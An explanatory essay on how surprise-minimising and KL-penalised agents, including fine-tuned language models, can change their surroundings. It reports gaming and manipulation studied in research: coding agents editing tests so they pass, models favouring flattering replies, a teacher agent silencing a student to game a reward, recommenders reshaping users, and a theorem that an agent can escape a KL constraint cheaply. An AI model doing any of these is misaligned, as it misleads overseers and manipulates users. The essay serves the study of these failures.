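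This worked in the maze, in Tetris and on a Butterflies grid of 32 by 32 cells, where the agent caught more than half the butterflies without any reward for catching them. But on a 10 by 10 grid, the agent could change the entropy by about the same amount in either direction, and it settled on raising it. In the simplified Atari game Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the agent matched one that learned from the score. In two others, Space Invaders and Seaquest, skilled play and random play produced similar entropy, so controlling entropy taught the agent little about playing well.

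In the full Atari version of Freeway, the pure surprise minimiser scored zero. The cars on the road keep moving whatever the player does. A surprise minimiser has reason to intervene in the activity around it only if it can change that activity. Likewise, a matching agent has no reason to try to change a river that nobody can influence.

*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) uses the small versions of the same two worlds and sets a harder standard: one agent should succeed in both with the same objective and settings, without anyone choosing whether it seeks or avoids surprise. The paper notes that minimising surprise in the maze can produce any policy of standing still.

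### A dark room that the training method built

A surprise minimiser in a maze does what its reward favours, but Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found agents in a "dark room" that their designer's rewards barely seemed to encourage. The agents were language models carrying out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation with a limit of 50 steps.

The model received a reward of 10 for completing a task. To speed up learning, it also had to predict a few features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program checked the predictions. The prediction reward at each step was 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous step. These rewards could add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, so they looked harmless compared with the reward of 10 for success.

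Eleven runs collapsed, across models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the ALFWorld runs, the models ended up making near-perfect predictions but completing almost no tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model trained without the prediction reward succeeded about half the time, while one trained with it had a success rate of zero by training step 85. The models had drifted towards familiar situations, where they could predict what came next without making progress on the task.

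Wang traced the collapse to the training method, GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. When every attempt fails, the small prediction rewards can be the main remaining difference between attempts. As a simplified example, if four failed attempts earn 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, their scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Making all four rewards ten times smaller gives the same scores. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the model collapsed each time.

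Removing only the division restored success to 51.6%. A control without the division or the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the prediction reward had not helped. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random rewards that varied as much but the model couldn't influence, success fell to 23.4% but did not collapse completely. The full dark room therefore seems to need a prediction score that the model can improve by behaving predictably. Once a model was in the dark room, nothing Wang tried got it out, including removing the division.

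This result is evidence about training more than about goals. Even if a designer writes an objective that gives predictability little weight, the learning algorithm can amplify its effect until it determines what the agent does. Calculating divergence from the written target would not have predicted this.

### Why some agents hid and others took control

SMiRL produced both kinds of behaviour with essentially the same reward. In Tetris, every piece brought disorder, which filled the agent's whole view, so the agent had to deal with it. In TwoRoom, the disorder stayed in another room, and the agent's model covered only what its camera showed. The maze had no disorder. The agent controlled its surroundings only when disorder reached something its model covered, it could reduce that disorder, and it had no easier way out, such as losing the game.

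A designer who supplies a fixed target can decide in advance what it covers. The agents that learned to control things out of sight show why this choice needs care. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots rewarded for reducing uncertainty would probably learn to trap or disable one another, because other robots are a source of uncertainty. An agent near living things might likewise learn to trap or destroy them, unless it judged that cooperating would reduce its uncertainty more later.

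Unlike an agent that keeps its surroundings predictable, an agent that matches a given distribution does not always have a reason to prevent movement. Suppose the target has the goat in each of four fields equally often. Fencing the goat into one field would leave a divergence from the target of 1.39 nats a day, so the agent has a reason to leave the gates open. If the designer had copied the target from the records of a farm that kept its goats penned, the agent would have a reason to build the fence, because doing so would reduce the divergence.

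## Language models, whose histories are mostly their own text

A language model writing a story adds one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the next state is the text so far plus that token. The model writes the whole history itself, with nothing like the wandering goat to change it, so what follows an action under the target distribution must match what follows it in the world.

### Fine-tuning as matching

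Developers train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it with a reward, often one learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Korbak explains that maximising the reward alone works badly because the best policy would write the highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse, with repetitive and less fluent output, in tasks from translation to code generation.

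The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a constant β that sets its weight:

objective = average reward − β × KL(fine-tuned model ‖ original model)

The model that maximises this objective is

target(text) = original probability of the text × exp(reward / β) / Z

Every other model's penalised reward is below the maximum by exactly β times the model's KL divergence from this target. Maximising the penalised reward and matching the target are therefore the same task, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022).

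Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound, and the model has three possible replies. The reward comes from raters who like praise, and β is 1.

| Reply | Original probability | Reward | Original probability × exp(reward) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vague | 0.60 | 1 | 1.63 | 28% |
| frank | 0.30 | 2 | 2.22 | 38% |
| flattering | 0.10 | 3 | 2.01 | 34% |

The next table compares three ways the fine-tuned model could behave.

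| Fine-tuned model | Average reward | KL from original | Reward minus penalty | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as the original | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.27 |
| matches the target | 2.06 | 0.30 | 1.77 | 0 |
| always flatters | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 1.07 |

The last two columns sum to 1.77 in every row, up to rounding, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. The penalty doesn't correct the raters' preference for praise. At β = 0.1, the target has the model flattering 99.99% of the time.

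An exact match is possible in principle, but Korbak notes that the model's parameters may not be able to express the target distribution. Some divergence would then remain, and the model couldn't reduce it by changing anything outside the text.

### When other people's words enter the history

A chatbot's history also contains its users' replies, and an agent's history contains web pages and the results of commands. This outside text can be a large share of the history. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions in which the terminal's output made up about 45% of the tokens.

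The probability of such a history again includes factors determined by the world. These factors are the same for the fine-tuned and original models, so they cancel in the KL divergence between the two models, as the real dynamics did in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Only the model's own tokens contribute to the penalty.

The training code follows the same rule. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a search engine. They wrote the objective over the whole history, including search results, but left the retrieved tokens out of both the main loss and the KL penalty because training on them could have unintended effects. Including these tokens in the penalty would also have compared two models' predictions of what a web page contains, which doesn't measure how the agent affected the page.

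Leaving the world's tokens out of the loss was already common in 2025. *R1-Searcher* (2025) masks retrieved documents, and *AlphaApollo* (2025) reports that earlier agent-training systems gave tool responses zero weight. The practice continued in 2026 in papers such as *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), which also keeps a KL penalty.

Researchers agree less about the penalty. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) still includes it in the objective for agents that use tools. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes it and reports comparable performance, citing suggestions that a model adapts more freely without it. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trains terminal agents without it by default. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*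 (2026) gives the standard penalised objective but sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero, following other recent work. These are research methods, so they don't establish what the largest developers do with their products. When β is zero, the agent has no distribution to match and only maximises reward.

Even with the penalty, the target combines the original model's behavior with the real dynamics and weights the result by reward. It doesn't separately specify how the world should behave, so any pressure to reshape the world has to come from the reward. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 when a program's tests pass. It can try to repair the program, which succeeds 30% of the time, or edit the tests so that they always pass. The original model edits the tests 1% of the time.

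| β | How often the best policy edits the tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% |

If the reward ignored the tests, the penalised agent would edit them 1% of the time however badly the program ran. A matching agent whose target contained only working programs would have a reason to fix a broken one.

One commenter on *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a LessWrong post, suspects that the KL penalty mostly works sentence by sentence, keeping the prose natural but barely restraining long-term plans. A model could then write beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat. The post observes that designers want to limit changes in outcomes, while the penalty limits changes in the model's actions. A small change in actions can cause a large change in outcomes, as when a short, ordinary-looking command deletes a database. *Reward Hacking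 in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that an agent's actions alter its later inputs, which gives it repeated chances to exploit small flaws in the reward.

### Staying close to a predictor of people

The original model is a predictor of what people write, so the penalty is less reassuring than it would be if the model were a person whom the designers trusted. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent can stay close to such a predictor without acting much like the people it predicts.

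Suppose a trusted operator never opens a certain sluice, but a predictor trained on a limited record of her actions still assigns a 1% probability to her opening it. An agent that opens the sluice 1% of the time has zero divergence from the predictor and infinite divergence from the operator. Training the predictor keeps the forward divergence, from the operator to the predictor, small, but it doesn't guarantee that the divergence from the agent to the operator is small.

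Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the record of human behaviour, and add a clause: after some event that has never happened, start pursuing the reward.
2. The record fits both versions equally well, so the predictor can't rule out the second one. It only gives it less weight, by an amount that depends on the length of the clause.
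3. Once the event happens, an agent can behave as the second version predicts. Its total divergence from the predictor is then limited by the length of the clause, however long it goes on acting.

If the clause takes 20 bits, the second version has about a millionth of the weight of the first, and the switch adds at most 13.9 nats. As with the dam, the agent incurs this penalty once, but the benefit recurs.

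Collecting more human data helps very little. With more data, the simplest unprecedented event still to come becomes harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem shows that a policy with almost the maximum reward exists within a modest KL budget. Whether that policy is dangerous depends on further assumptions, mainly that the reward is so flawed that near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, and that the agent can find such behaviour.

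Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. They capped the total KL divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation, instead of using the usual per-token penalty, because they had found a fixed penalty hard to tune. A weak penalty had no effect once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, and a strong one stopped the agent from learning at all.

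With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its 20 nats on the first few replies, because once both sides were silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent's behavior shifted in the same direction, but it could not reliably keep the student silent. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

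In this history, the student is part of the world. The agent, which plays the teacher, changed the student's behaviour because the reward favoured the change, and the KL limit applied only to the teacher's tokens. With the same total KL budget, longer conversations had at least as high a proportion of empty teacher replies as shorter ones, even though their average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence, since a small allowance per token can add up to a large one over all the tokens an agent produces.

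The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple and earned a good reward, but it was simple for a different reason than the theorem's policies, which are simple because they maximise the reward. Silence also did no serious harm, and Mixtral is far from an ideal predictor. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

The proposed remedy is a more cautious predictor. If three credible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and zero, an ordinary predictor averages them, while the cautious one uses the lowest, zero, and so rules the action out. When the hypotheses disagree, the lowest values add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true description of the person is among the credible hypotheses, any agent within a given KL budget of this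 predictor is also within that budget of the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and such an agent might give up some superhuman performance.

That loss was the main complaint in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One commenter wrote that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend past ideas of normal behaviour too. The first disagreed, because people can recognise a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it. This seems right for outcomes that are easy to check, but checking the outcome doesn't check the side effects of those steps. Another suggestion was to apply the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would also have to look normal,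 which might rule out a teacher who says nothing for a whole lesson.

Designers can also build caution into the reward model by having it give low scores to unfamiliar answers. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on this kind of reward did better without the KL penalty, whereas one trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with it. The result applies to answers to prompts, where the model still writes everything after the question.

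### Whether prediction alone gives a reason to change people

A model that only predicts has no reward to pursue, but it might still benefit from a more predictable world. If a reader chooses politics and sport equally often, the best possible forecast of each choice has an average surprise of 0.69 nats. If the reader comes to choose politics 90% of the time, that minimum falls to 0.33 nats. Better forecasting could not have achieved this reduction without a change in the reader.

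Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learners exploit this opportunity. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their name for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner doesn't respond to it.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for both minimizes the current error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable on the next step, so the learner can accept a larger error now for a smaller one later. Ordinary training almost never led the learner to do this, because it adjusts each prediction only to reduce the current error.

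The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had made their own future easier scored better and so were copied more. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made such learners more common. In a second test, a learner meant to maximise only its immediate reward could give up some of it to increase its later reward. Population-based training again led learners to favour later reward, and Q-learning, a standard method, did so in three of five runs without a population.

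They then simulated a news service whose recommender predicts what users will click. They built the simulation so that showing people a topic increases their interest in it, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from changing its users.

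Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the changes it had made, largely solved the problem in the two small tests but didn't work for the news service.

In its first stage of training, a language model predicts a fixed collection of text that its outputs can't change, so it has no incentive to reshape the world. That incentive can arise once the model's outputs affect the data on which developers later train or judge it. If a company repeatedly kept whichever model best predicted its own users, this would be a slow version of population-based training. The pressure would probably be weak with only a few models to choose from.

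Some developers now train agents to predict the part of the history that comes from the world. Zhang and colleagues did this with recorded sessions, which the model can't influence. Shrivastava and colleagues used the agent's own sessions, adding a loss for failing to predict the terminal's output after each command. A model with 8 billion parameters then solved 5.17% of the tasks in a standard benchmark on the first attempt, up from 2.70%. It also became better at predicting the output in another model's sessions, so it hadn't merely learned to choose commands with predictable results.

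At four times the recommended weight, however, training could collapse into sessions whose output was easy to predict but useless. The added loss does not directly reinforce commands that produce predictable output, so the collapse probably happened because the same parameters produce both the predictions and the commands. The collapse resembles the dark room that Wang found in household agents, though those agents were rewarded for their predictions. Rewarded predictions can also become vague. In *VAGEN* (2025), agents rewarded by a language-model judge for describing their surroundings drifted towards generic statements that would satisfy the judge in almost any situation.

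Shrivastava and colleagues also continued training with the prediction loss alone, without reward for solving tasks. After they discarded sessions with malformed commands, success rose 10.0 percentage points on one set of unfamiliar tasks and 5.2 on another, but fell 3.9 on a third. Learning about the world may not explain all such gains. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained agents on observations that didn't match what had happened. The agents' predictions became much less accurate, but they kept a substantial part of the improvement on their tasks. They also considered more possible actions and repeated themselves less.

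None of these agents had people to influence. A terminal responds to a command the same way however often an agent uses it, whereas the readers in Krueger and colleagues' simulation came to want more of whatever they saw.
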